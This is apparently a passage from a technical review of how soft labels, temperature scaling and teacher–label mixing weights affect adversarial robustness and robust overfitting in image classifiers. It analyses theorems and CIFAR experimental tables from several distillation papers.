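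If the teacher receives only the clean image x, as in Adversarially Robust Distillation, its output is constant throughout the ball. A student that matches the target then has zero slope at any α, and its margin is also finite if the label term uses the attacked image too. On this reasoning alone, evaluating the teacher at x is the better way to reduce sensitivity. However, the target then stays the same even when a perturbation changes what the image shows.

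Real students do not match their targets throughout a ball, because they train on only one attacked version of each image at a time. The derivation describes the behavior that the loss rewards, but a trained network may behave noticeably differently.

### A theorem about the weights

A theorem in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) states that soft labels lower the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the model's weights.

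They studied sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels but by any amount. Training against such attacks is slow because a good attack takes about 20 steps per image. Using a one-step attack instead causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but has almost no resistance to stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, with attacks allowed to change up to 20 pixels, the standard method had a robust accuracy of 36.2% after training with 20-step attacks and 0.0% after training with one-step attacks. Robust accuracy was measured with Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks adapted to this setting.

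The theorem starts from two assumptions: each logit changes at a rate of at most L_θ when the weights change, and at a rate of at most L_x when the input changes. Zhong and colleagues then compare the worst-case loss on one image at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The two losses differ by at most A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, where

A = 2L_θ × (the sum of tₖ over the classes whose probability is higher at θ₂ than at θ₁)

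With a one-hot label, the sum can be 1, so A can reach 2L_θ. With a soft label that gives every class some probability, A is lower, because the predicted probabilities add up to one and cannot all rise together, so the sum always leaves out at least one positive term. The slope of the logits with respect to the input, L_x, appears only as an assumption and does not depend on the label. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that soft labels make a model less sensitive to its input.

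The reduction is also small. In the worst case, every class rises except the one with the lowest target probability, which gives A = 2L_θ(1 − min tₖ). With ten classes, the lowest target probability cannot exceed 0.1, so no soft label can reduce A by more than 10%. Label smoothing at α = 0.1 reduces it by 1%.

Zhong and colleagues also show that soft labels do not address a second problem. The gradient of the adversarial loss can jump when a small change in the weights moves the attack to a different perturbation. The jump can be larger when the two perturbations are farther apart, and sparse perturbations can be far apart because they can fall on entirely different pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and the budgets commonly used for CIFAR-10, the absolute differences between two perturbations can total 720 for sparse attacks and about 193 for L∞ attacks. To reduce the jump, Zhong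 and colleagues averaged the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones.

The experiments test the two remedies separately. The soft labels came from self-adaptive training, which starts with the one-hot label. In the second half of training, it repeatedly replaces the target with 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the model's current prediction. TRADES combines both remedies because it uses the model's output on the clean image as the soft label for the attacked image. The table gives robust accuracy after one-step training.

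| Loss | Without self-adaptive training | With self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| Average of clean and adversarial loss | 2.6% | 30.3% |
| TRADES, attack raises cross-entropy | 31.0% | 61.4% |
| TRADES, attack raises KL divergence | 55.4% | 59.4% |

Soft labels prevented catastrophic overfitting, but averaging the losses did not. With random noise added to the training images, the best combination reached 63.0% in 50 minutes of training. A 20-step version with the same additions reached 65.5% but took more than five hours.

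Soft labels also helped when the baseline had not collapsed. Adding self-adaptive training to the ordinary 20-step method raised robust accuracy from 36.2% to 55.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 80.4%. The bound changes by at most a tenth, which is unlikely to explain so large a gain. The theorem also covers label smoothing, which scored 0.0% even after a search for the best settings, and this weakens the explanation further. Unlike label smoothing, self-adaptive training uses the model's own predictions and gives less weight to images with uncertain targets, so softer labels may account for only part of its benefit.

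One further test comes close to varying α by changing the factor of 0.9 that sets how quickly the original label loses its share of the target. In the best combination, robust accuracy was 63.0% with a factor of 0.9, 60.4% with 0.7 and 55.4% with 0.5, so keeping the label for longer helped. Robust accuracy was similar whether the attack used the hard label (62.6%) or the soft label (63.0%).

Zhong and colleagues examined smoothness only with respect to the weights. They plotted the loss as the weights moved along the two directions of greatest curvature and found a smoother surface with self-adaptive training. Self-adaptive training barely changed the curvature itself, while TRADES reduced it considerably. This fits their theory, in which soft labels limit how fast the loss changes and the averaged loss limits how abruptly its gradient changes.

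Even if soft labels were directly linked to sparse robustness, that would be little evidence about small perturbations. Changing 20 colour pixels completely can move an image by up to √60 ≈ 7.7 in Euclidean distance, compared with the usual limit of 0.5 for Euclidean attacks. The slope very close to an image need not predict what happens that far away.

### Constraining the slope directly

Training can limit a model's sensitivity to its input without changing the labels. Chiron and colleagues restrict the Lipschitz constant of every layer. The constant of the whole network cannot exceed the product of the layers' constants, so this sets an upper limit L on the slope everywhere. They compared such networks with unconstrained ones on CIFAR-10. In the table, only the row marked PGD used adversarial training. A positive value in the third column indicates overconfidence.

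| Training | Clean accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | AutoAttack, Euclidean ε = 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 93.0% | +4.7 | 0.3% | – |
| Label smoothing | 93.1% | −4.8 | 0.6% | – |
| PGD training | 87.0% | +7.6 | 61.9% | – |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | −23.0 | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | −13.5 | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | +1.5 | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | +5.5 | 32.8% | 0.8% |

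The first three rows are evidence against the idea that soft labels improve robustness by reducing overconfidence. Label smoothing turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one with almost no robustness, while PGD training produced the most overconfident and most robust model in the table. A softer target might still help a model that already has adversarial training, but these rows do not test that.

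Limiting the slope produced robustness without adversarial examples. Tightening the limit L from 128 to 4 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.8% to 51.8%, but tightening it to 1 lowered accuracy again. A network with a very low limit cannot produce large margins and misclassifies more clean images. None of the constrained networks matched the accuracy of PGD training under attack.

LiST, the method named in the paper's title, adjusts L after every epoch until the network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 34.7 from each of four starting values between 0.01 and 10, and the resulting network had 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Chiron and colleagues raised this to 53.0% by subtracting a constant from the correct class's logit in the loss, which forces the network to build a larger margin, but clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9%. A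 mixed target instead lowers the optimal margin, so it would increase the certified radius only if it reduced the slope by a larger factor than the margin.

L is also only an upper limit on the model's slope, not a measurement of it. At L = 128, the bound certified only 0.8% of images at a radius of 36/255, yet a third of images withstood AutoAttack at more than three times that distance. The actual slopes around those images must usually have been far below the limit.

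Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use a method that needs less computation and penalises slope only at points sampled during training. They add random noise to each training image to make a neighbour, then penalise the network if the distance between the two images' embeddings (the internal features the last layer uses to classify) is more than L times the distance between the images. They point out that a smaller L also brings the embeddings of different classes closer together, so both parts of the ratio that gives the certified radius again shrink.

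The penalty did not achieve its target, since with L set to 0.032, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit. On MNIST, the penalty raised the average Euclidean change needed to flip a prediction from 0.91 to 1.79 for a network with an ordinary softmax classifier. Khan and colleagues concluded that it gave such networks almost no benefit outside MNIST. The penalty worked better with a classifier that compares each embedding with a stored example of each class, but on CIFAR-10 the average change needed to fool that classifier was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

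Khan and colleagues measure sensitivity as the average ratio of embedding distance to image distance over the sampled pairs. They note that this average is not the Lipschitz constant, which takes too much computation to find exactly for a deep network. An average over random neighbours can miss the direction in which the output changes fastest, which is the direction an attack searches for.

Neither they nor Zhong and colleagues nor Chiron and colleagues trained students at several values of α and measured each student's slope, meaning how fast its output changes with its input. A researcher running this test would need to use the same teacher and attack for every student and search for the steepest direction around each test image. They would also need to report the margin divided by the slope, because smaller logits alone could reduce the slope.

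## Choosing the mixture to reduce label noise: self-distillation with fixed and fitted weights

Robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training, is easier to measure than a model's slope, and there is more evidence on how mixed targets affect it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, tried to reduce it by smoothing the student's outputs with soft labels and its weights by averaging. They fixed the temperature and mixing weight in advance. Dong and colleagues then argued that soft labels work by reducing label noise, and chose both values by fitting them to held-out images.

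### Two self-teachers and averaged weights

The soft labels in the 2021 method come from two teachers with the same architecture as the student, a robust teacher trained adversarially and a standard teacher trained normally. Chen and colleagues used the robust teacher's checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and the standard teacher's checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy. The robust teacher's checkpoint was therefore saved before its robust accuracy began to decline.

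AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, a summary of the paper, describes the loss as a weighted sum of three terms, which in the notation used here is

w₀ CE(y, p) + w₁ D(qᵣ, p) + w₂ D(qₛ, p)

Here qᵣ and qₛ are the outputs of the robust and standard teachers, and D is the distillation loss. If the weights sum to 1 and every term uses the same attacked image at T = 1, this loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the single mixed target w₀y + w₁qᵣ + w₂qₛ. According to AI-Scholar, Chen and colleagues believed that robust overfitting comes partly from fitting adversarial examples from early in training too closely, and they used soft labels to limit this.

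To smooth the weights, they used stochastic weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the student's weights during training and uses the averaged network for predictions. They started averaging at the first learning rate cut, when robust overfitting also starts.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the full method, which combines soft labels with weight averaging, raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points. These ranges do not show how much the mixed target contributed on its own. The tests covered five image datasets, L∞ and Euclidean attacks, and three forms of adversarial training. The researchers also tested the models on adversarial examples made for other models, to check that the gains did not come from making gradients useless to an attacker.

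### Label noise without annotation mistakes

To quantify implicit label noise, Dong and colleagues measure how far the attack moves the true label distribution, from P(Y|x) for the original image to P(Y′|x′) for the attacked one. Their measure is total variation distance, which for two distributions a and b is

TV(a, b) = ½ Σₖ |aₖ − bₖ|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that a and b give to any set of classes.

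Label noise is the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from their true label, where the true label is drawn at random from the true distribution. If two random labels have distributions a and b, they disagree with probability at least TV(a, b), the total variation distance, however they depend on each other. A mismatch between the assigned and true label distributions therefore guarantees some label noise.

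Dong and colleagues assume that the original dataset has no annotation noise, so its labels follow P(Y|x). Adversarial training copies each label to the attacked image, whose label should follow P(Y′|x′). The remaining step is to show that the attack moves the true distribution by at least some amount. They first take an ideal case, in which the attacker has the true probabilities and takes one step of length ε in the direction that most reduces the annotated class's probability. The proof then has three steps:

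1. The total variation distance is at least half the fall in the annotated class's probability.
2. That fall is at least ε times the length of the gradient, minus a correction for curvature.
3. The gradient is zero at the nearest input where the annotated class has probability 1. If the curvature has a minimum size, the gradient must grow with distance from that input, and an image whose annotated class is less certain must be farther away.

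Averaging over N training images gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

label noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − Q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

Q is the data quality, the average true probability of the annotated class on the original images. L limits how fast that probability changes with the image, and σₘ and σ_M are the lower and upper limits on its curvature. The last term allows for chance in a finite training set and is only about 0.006 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at 95% probability.

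The first term grows with ε because a longer step lowers the annotated class's probability further. It also grows as Q falls because this probability changes quickly around ambiguous images but slowly around clear ones, where it is near its maximum. For example, a small change leaves an obvious cat obvious but can change which class is more likely for an image that could be a cat or a dog.

This holds only for small perturbations. The subtracted curvature term grows with ε², so the bound stops rising at ε = (1 − Q)σₘ/(Lσ_M) and falls below zero at no more than twice that value. The theorem then no longer guarantees any noise, though the actual noise need not fall. For L∞ attacks, which most of the experiments use, the proof also multiplies the curvature term by the square root of the number of pixel values, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. If Q = 1, the theorem does not guarantee noise at any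 ε.

The curvature assumption is also hard to satisfy. Dong and colleagues require the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to be positive. This cannot hold at the peak of a probability, where the surface curves downwards, so the assumption makes sense only if it refers to the size of the curvature. The proof also uses the curvature between x and the nearest image whose label is certain, although the stated limits apply only within ε of x.

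### A tenth of the probability

Dong and colleagues' simple case, in which the attack moves a tenth of the true probability, does not depend on these assumptions. Suppose a training set has 1,000 copies of an image that is certainly a cat. The attack moves a share η = 0.1 of the true probability away from cat and spreads it evenly over nine other classes, so cat has 0.9 and each of the others has about 0.011. The total variation distance is

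½ × (0.1 + 9 × 0.011) = 0.1

If annotators drew labels for the 1,000 attacked copies from the new distribution, about 900 of the labels would be "cat" and 100 would be something else. Adversarial training labels all 1,000 as cats, so about 100 labels are wrong.

The only fault in these labels is that they are too certain, and cat is still the most likely class for every copy. A target of 0.9 for cat and 0.011 for each other class would correct them exactly. Label smoothing with α = 0.11 produces this target without a trained teacher.

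The example also contains no contradictory labels, because every copy has the same label, so the link to overfitting is less direct. With ordinary annotation noise, similar images have different labels, and a network that memorises these contradictions does worse on new images. Attacks could still create contradictions by making some cats look more like dogs and some dogs more like cats. Dong and colleagues suggest applying the example to inputs with similar features, but their theorem bounds only the amount of label noise, not how much it harms accuracy.

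### From a perfect classifier to a trained one

A real attack uses a trained network rather than the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues extend the argument to this case by showing that an adversarially trained network's output can approximate the true distribution, which also justifies using such a network as the teacher.

Their proof covers the training images with M balls of a chosen radius r ≥ ε. Within a ball, the images are close together and should have similar true distributions, so the average of their one-hot labels estimates that distribution. If the network's output cannot change quickly inside the ball, it cannot fit each label separately, and the lowest loss requires an output close to the average. The total variation distance between the network's output and the true distribution is then at most

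√(κMK ln(2/δ)/(2N)) + ((3/2 − 1/K)L_θ + L)r

where K is the number of classes, L_θ limits the slope of the network's output, and κ sets how many training images the guarantee covers.

The first term is small only if each ball contains many images. For a guarantee that covers half of the training set at 95% probability, a ten-class problem needs an average of about 3,700 images per ball to reduce this term to 0.1. At that size, about 13 balls would have to cover all of CIFAR-10. Balls that large make the second term large unless the slopes are very small. If every image needs its own ball, the first term is about 6, which guarantees nothing because the distance cannot exceed 1.

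The proof therefore gives a reason why a trained network might approximate the true probabilities, but not a useful estimate of the error for real images. The matching bound on label noise subtracts the errors at both the original and the attacked image. Part of what it subtracts grows in proportion to ε, as the positive term does, so there may be no ε at which the bound is positive.

### Experiments on the source of overfitting

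To test whether copied labels cause overfitting, Dong and colleagues trained a network on a fixed set of adversarial examples. They attacked each of 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images once, using a robust network from an early-stopped run. They then used standard training to fit a new network to these examples for 1,000 epochs, keeping the original labels. At ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit, the test error fell, rose markedly and later fell again. This overfitting did not occur without the perturbation. Robust overfitting therefore does not require an attack that changes during training.

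They repeated the experiment with random Gaussian noise, which should make an image harder to see without making it resemble any particular class. They used a radius of 80/255 to bring the test error close to that in the adversarial case, and saw no overfitting. Larger pixel changes are therefore not enough to cause it. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because an attack also adds a pattern that pushes each image towards other classes, and a network may learn misleading features from that pattern whether or not people would label the image differently. Neither experiment measured the true label distribution of an attacked image.

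Two further experiments used full adversarial training to test the predictions about ε and data quality. Overfitting grew with the perturbation limit and did not occur at ε = 0. To estimate data quality, Dong and colleagues trained ten robust networks from different random starting points and scored each image by the average probability the networks gave its label when the image was unperturbed. Training on the highest-scoring images reduced the overfitting. These images are also the easiest to classify, so the result also fits Lee and Chung's preferred explanation, that robust overfitting comes from examples the student cannot learn robustly.

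Very long training runs provide the last piece of evidence. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again. Researchers had seen this during ordinary training, usually on datasets with many wrong labels. When Dong and colleagues adversarially trained WRN-28-5, a fairly large residual network, on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate, its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and rise, while a small one improved throughout. They concluded that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent.

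The second fall also appeared with cyclic and cosine learning rate schedules. It did not appear within 1,000 epochs when the learning rate dropped in steps, possibly because the rate had become too small for the network to change much. Most adversarial training uses stepped schedules and far fewer epochs, so waiting for the second fall is impractical. Double descent makes label noise a more plausible cause but does not rule out others.

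Label noise may add to robust overfitting in image classifiers, but robust overfitting can also occur without it. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) found it in linear classifiers trained on noiseless data, even when the training perturbations were consistent with the true labels. After the classifier reached 100% robust training accuracy, weakening the penalty on the weights much further made it substantially worse on new data. Early stopping avoided the problem, as it does in deep networks.

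Later methods nevertheless adopted the label-noise explanation. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) starts from the claim that one-hot labels are noisy because they do not reflect the shift an attack causes. *Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) links robust overfitting to memorising noisy labels.

### Two theorems about better targets

If the one-hot label is too far from P(Y′|x′), a closer training target should help. To build one, Dong and colleagues take a teacher from an earlier adversarial training run, adjust its temperature, and mix its output with the one-hot label. They give one theorem for the temperature scaling and another for the mixing.

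By the temperature theorem, if the teacher classifies an attacked image correctly, some temperature T brings the teacher's output at least as close to the true distribution as it is at T = 1. This is trivial as stated, because T = 1 satisfies it. The proof gives a more useful comparison with the one-hot label. Raising T continuously lowers the top class's probability, so at some T that probability equals the class's true probability, and the teacher's soft label is then at least as close to the true distribution as the one-hot label is.

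The mixing theorem applies when the teacher misclassifies the attacked image and the most likely true class has a probability of at least 1/2. It states that some α brings the mixture at least as close to the true distribution as the teacher's output alone. This too is trivially true, at α = 1, but the proof constructs a particular α. A teacher that picks the wrong class must give the right one less than 1/2, and therefore less than its true probability. Adding some of the one-hot label raises the right class to its true probability P* when

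α = (1 − P*)/(1 − q*)

where q* is the teacher's probability for that class. The rest of the proof shows that the gain on the right class outweighs any new error on the other classes. It assumes that the annotated class is still the most likely class after the attack. If the attack has changed the most likely class, adding the label moves the target the wrong way.

A three-class example shows what each adjustment does. Suppose the true distribution at x′ is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is annotated. A teacher with logits 3, 1 and 0 outputs (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) at T = 1, a total variation distance of 0.14 from the true distribution. At T = 1.57, it outputs (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to two decimal places. Now suppose the attack fools the teacher, which outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The formula gives α = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and the mixture is (0.70, 0.26, 0.04). The table gives this distance for each target.

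| Target | Teacher right, T = 1.57 | Teacher fooled |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Teacher alone | less than 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Mixed target, α = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Mixed target, α = 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Here too, no single α is best for both images. At α = 0.8, the target for the image the teacher gets wrong is only slightly closer to the truth than the one-hot label. In a training set made up only of these two cases, α = 0.8 would give a smaller average distance than α = 0.43 if the teacher was right on more than two-thirds of the images.

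The theorems show that good values of T and α exist for each image, but one pair may not suit every image. To test whether shared values were reasonable, Dong and colleagues made a dataset with known label distributions. They blended each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class, took the blending proportions as the true distribution, and kept the first image's label. The best temperatures for individual images were mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 when the image was correctly classified, and the best α values were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 when it was misclassified.

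They concluded that a universal setting was possible. However, their notation suggests that every image had the same blending proportion. If so, every image also had the same highest true probability, which would make the best values cluster more than under real attacks. They found the best α only for misclassified images, and correctly classified ones may need a different value.

The theorems also concern only the distance between two probability distributions. Neither theorem shows that training on a closer target reduces robust overfitting or improves robust accuracy.

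### Fitting the temperature and the mixing weight

The true label distributions of real images are unknown, so Dong and colleagues choose T and α by validation likelihood. They attack a held-out set of images and look for the values that minimise the average of −log t_y, where t_y is the probability the mixture gives to the annotated class. This average is again a cross-entropy, so with enough labels drawn from the true distributions, those distributions would give the lowest value.

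The mixture needs a substitute for the one-hot label in this calculation. If it included the held-out image's actual label, the best choice would always be α = 0, since the annotated class would then have probability 1 and the loss would be zero. Dong and colleagues use a surrogate network from the end of a long adversarial training run. This network has overfitted the one-hot labels, so its output on a new image approximates what those labels would have taught it to predict. With f for the teacher's probabilities and s for the surrogate's, T and α minimise the average of

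−log[α f(x′; T) + (1 − α) s(x′; T)]_y

The fit takes little compute because it uses only the two networks' logits on the held-out images. However, the method also requires an earlier adversarial training run to produce the teacher.

The procedure is an imperfect measure of label noise because the surrogate can be wrong about a held-out image, whereas the label in the training mixture is always the annotated class. If the surrogate is often wrong, the fit may give the label too little weight and set α too high.

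The held-out labels also come from the original images. If an attack made a cat look half like a dog, "cat" would still count as the only right answer in the fit. The fit therefore favors mixtures that predict an attacked image's original label over mixtures that match its true label distribution, and Dong and colleagues argue that the two can differ. In practice, the fit corrects overconfidence on attacked images but cannot detect how much the attack has changed their content.

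The fitted settings do work well, though. Dong and colleagues trained students over a range of temperatures at α = 0.8 and over a range of mixing weights at T = 2. The best-performing values matched the fitted ones.

### What fitting changes

The main comparison used ResNet-18, a small residual network, trained against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints, and clean accuracy at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

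| Dataset | Training target | Best | Last | Gap | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 | 82.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | T = 2, α = 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 | 82.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fitted: T = 1.47, α = 0.8 | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 | 84.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 | 57.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | T = 2, α = 0.5 | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 | 57.24% |
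| CIFAR-100 | Fitted: T = 1.53, α = 0.83 | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 | 58.80% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One-hot | 17.20% | 15.40% | 1.80 | 47.72% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | T = 2, α = 0.5 | 17.86% | 17.18% | 0.68 | 47.73% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fitted: T = 1.23, α = 0.85 | 18.29% | 18.39% | −0.10 | 47.46% |

Fitting the weights nearly removed the gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the fitted student finished 7.38 points ahead of the one-hot student, but most of that lead came from avoiding the late decline, which early stopping also avoids. At their best checkpoints, the fitted student led by 1.70 points, and the fixed mixture already led by 1.41. Fitting also removed most of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy when choosing a checkpoint on CIFAR-10, because clean accuracy rose by only 0.21 points between the best and last checkpoints,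 compared with 2.24 points under one-hot labels. The fitted students kept their robust accuracy in a longer, 400-epoch test.

The fitted weights are all well above 0.5, so the teacher can override the label. The better results could come from correcting labels that no longer suit the attacked image, or from making the one-hot label harder to memorise. Dong and colleagues did not compare the fitted teacher with label smoothing of similar strength, which would have helped separate these explanations.

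They also varied the network, the training method and the attack used for testing on CIFAR-10. The next table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, with the gap between the best and last checkpoints in brackets.

| Variation | One-hot | T = 2, α = 0.5 | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 network | 42.21% (3.09) | 43.59% (0.90) | 44.27% (0.03) |
| WRN-28-5 network | 49.85% (6.96) | 51.08% (2.68) | 51.47% (0.37) |
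| WRN-34-10 network | 52.29% (6.25) | 53.11% (2.14) | 54.17% (0.46) |
| TRADES training | 48.50% (2.97) | 48.74% (1.22) | 48.75% (0.36) |
| One-step attack in training | 41.96% (6.57) | 42.82% (1.21) | 44.11% (0.36) |
| Tested with 1,000-step PGD | 50.64% (7.64) | 51.79% (3.36) | 52.05% (0.34) |
| Tested with Square Attack | 53.47% (4.57) | 54.39% (1.47) | 55.23% (0.06) |
| Tested with RayS | 55.76% (4.13) | 56.59% (1.09) | 57.74% (0.20) |

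Square Attack and RayS do not use the model's gradients, so the improvement under them is evidence that soft labels did not merely make gradients harder to follow. The benefit at the best checkpoint was smallest with TRADES, at 0.25 points. TRADES already uses its own soft label, which may leave less for a teacher to add.

The comparison with T = 2 and α = 0.5 is a little unfair to Chen and colleagues, who used those values with a standard teacher and weight averaging. Dong and colleagues therefore also tested the full recipe, with fixed and fitted values for the robust teacher. They included the SVHN dataset of photographed house numbers and tried a different averaging rule, which at each training step keeps 99.9% of the current average and adds 0.1% of the new weights. The table gives robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints.

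| Dataset and averaging | Fixed T = 2, α = 0.5 | Fitted T and α |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original averaging | 49.98%, then 49.89% | 50.03%, then 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 99.9% rule from epoch 80 | 49.00%, then 48.04% | 49.35%, then 49.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 99.9% rule from the start | 49.01%, then 48.01% | 49.32%, then 49.25% |
| SVHN, original averaging | 47.88%, then 46.46% | 50.58%, then 50.09% |

With the original averaging on CIFAR-10, the fixed mixture had almost no robust overfitting, so fitting the weights could improve little. Under the 99.9% rule, the fixed mixture's overfitting gap returned to about one point, while the fitted mixture's stayed at 0.1 or below. Averaging began at epoch 80 in both the first and second rows, so the averaging rule caused the larger gap in the second.

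On SVHN, one-hot training reached 47.83% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and fell to 39.77% by the end. The fixed recipe prevented most of that fall but raised the best-checkpoint accuracy by only 0.05 points, while the fitted version raised it by 2.75 points. At the best checkpoint, clean accuracy was 90.54% for the fitted version and 91.59% for the fixed recipe.

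## Adversarial Knowledge Distillation: varying the mixing weight

Dong and colleagues chose the mixing weight by fitting it to held-out images. In 2022, Maroto and colleagues instead trained students with several values of the mixing weight α, using both robust and standard teachers, and compared the students' accuracy. They called the method Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD). As in self-distillation, the teacher and student usually had the same architecture.

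### The loss and the reasons for it

The student minimises

CE(αq(x′) + (1 − α)y, p(x′))

where q(x′) and p(x′) are the teacher's and the student's outputs on the attacked image. The attack still uses the one-hot label y. The loss has no temperature, so the teacher's probabilities enter at T = 1.

Maroto and colleagues give two reasons for this design besides the claims about overconfidence and the Lipschitz constant. Evaluating the teacher at x′ makes the student match the teacher on the attacked image, whereas earlier methods used the teacher's output on the clean image. Keeping some of the one-hot label lets the student compensate for poor soft labels, which they expected the teacher to produce for images that are hard to learn or wrongly labelled.

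The first choice makes the second more important because the teacher may misclassify x′ too. The attack targets the student, but an image that fools one network often fools another.

In most of the experiments, the teacher and student were both ResNet-18s. The teacher trained for up to 50 epochs and the student for 50. Any adversarial training used seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy below is measured against AutoAttack at the same ε unless another attack is named.

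### A standard teacher and the override threshold

A standard teacher is trained only on clean images and has almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10, it raised the student's clean accuracy from 84.22% to 86.28% at α = 0.5 but lowered robust accuracy from 46.99% to 44.63%. At α = 0.6, robust accuracy dropped to 39.80%, while clean accuracy barely changed, at 86.22%. Both students learned from teachers stopped at epoch 20, so only the mixing weight differed.

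This drop coincides with the point at which a teacher can first override the label. To do so, the teacher must favor a wrong class over the annotated class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is impossible at α = 0.5 but takes a lead of just over 0.67 at α = 0.6. If an attack fools the teacher into giving the wrong class 0.95 and the annotated class 0.04, the lead of 0.91 is enough to override the label at α = 0.6 but not at α = 0.5.

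| α | Target for the annotated class | Target for the wrong class | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 | −0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.71 | −0.93 |

At α = 0.6, the loss is lowest when the student makes the mistake the attack was meant to cause. The margin changes gradually across the threshold and is already close to zero at α = 0.5, which may be why the student trained at that value was less robust than one trained without a teacher.

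This explanation is an inference, since Maroto and colleagues did not calculate the threshold or report how often the standard teacher misclassified the training examples. Their other results can test it. If it is correct, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 should do less harm with a teacher that misclassifies fewer examples or is less confident in its errors.

| Dataset | Teacher | Robust accuracy, α = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, α = 0.6 | Fall |
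|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 44.63% ± 0.61 | 39.80% ± 1.53 | 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained at ε = 2/255 | 46.13% ± 0.43 | 45.42% ± 0.18 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 21.23% | 19.56% | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of four standard teachers | 21.98% | 20.85% | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained at ε = 2/255 | 22.33% | 22.12% | 0.21 |

Even a little adversarial training removed most of the fall on both datasets. Averaging four teachers also reduced it, as expected if the four make different mistakes and their average is less confident. The fall was smaller on CIFAR-100, where a teacher has a hundred classes and is probably less confident in any one of them. The CIFAR-10 figures are means of four runs, given with one standard deviation. The CIFAR-100 figures have no error bars, so the smallest differences there may be noise.

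The main results table in the 2022 paper understates how well the standard teacher can do on CIFAR-100. It reports the student with the highest clean accuracy, which was trained at α = 0.6 and reached 62.09% clean and 19.56% robust accuracy. Training without a teacher gave 56.91% clean and 19.67% robust accuracy. With the same teacher at α = 0.5, the student reached 61.90% clean and 21.23% robust accuracy, better than training without a teacher on both measures.

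### Showing the teacher the clean image

If fooled teachers cause the loss of robustness, showing the teacher the clean image should prevent it. Maroto and colleagues tested Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), which does this and normally trains the student on the teacher's soft labels alone, equivalent to α = 1. With a standard teacher on CIFAR-10, the RSLAD student reached 46.11% robust accuracy, 6.3 points more than the AKD student at α = 0.6, despite the higher α. RSLAD also trains the student on clean images, so the teacher's input is not the only difference, but the result supports the inference.

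They then added the one-hot label to both parts of the RSLAD loss and stopped the teacher early. Together, these changes raised robust accuracy from 46.11% to 46.39% and left clean accuracy at 85.47%, so the gain from mixing alone is unknown. Over a range of mixing weights, giving the label more weight improved clean accuracy and giving the teacher more weight improved robustness, whichever kind of teacher they used. The best compromises were near α = 0.5.

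The next table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 with mixing and early-stopped teachers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Teacher | RSLAD with mixing | AKD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.47%, 46.39% | 86.28%, 44.63% |
| Four standard teachers | 85.82%, 46.49% | 86.91%, 45.64% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 2/255 | 85.40%, 46.51% | 86.25%, 46.13% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 8/255 | 82.60%, 47.31% | 82.70%, 47.66% |

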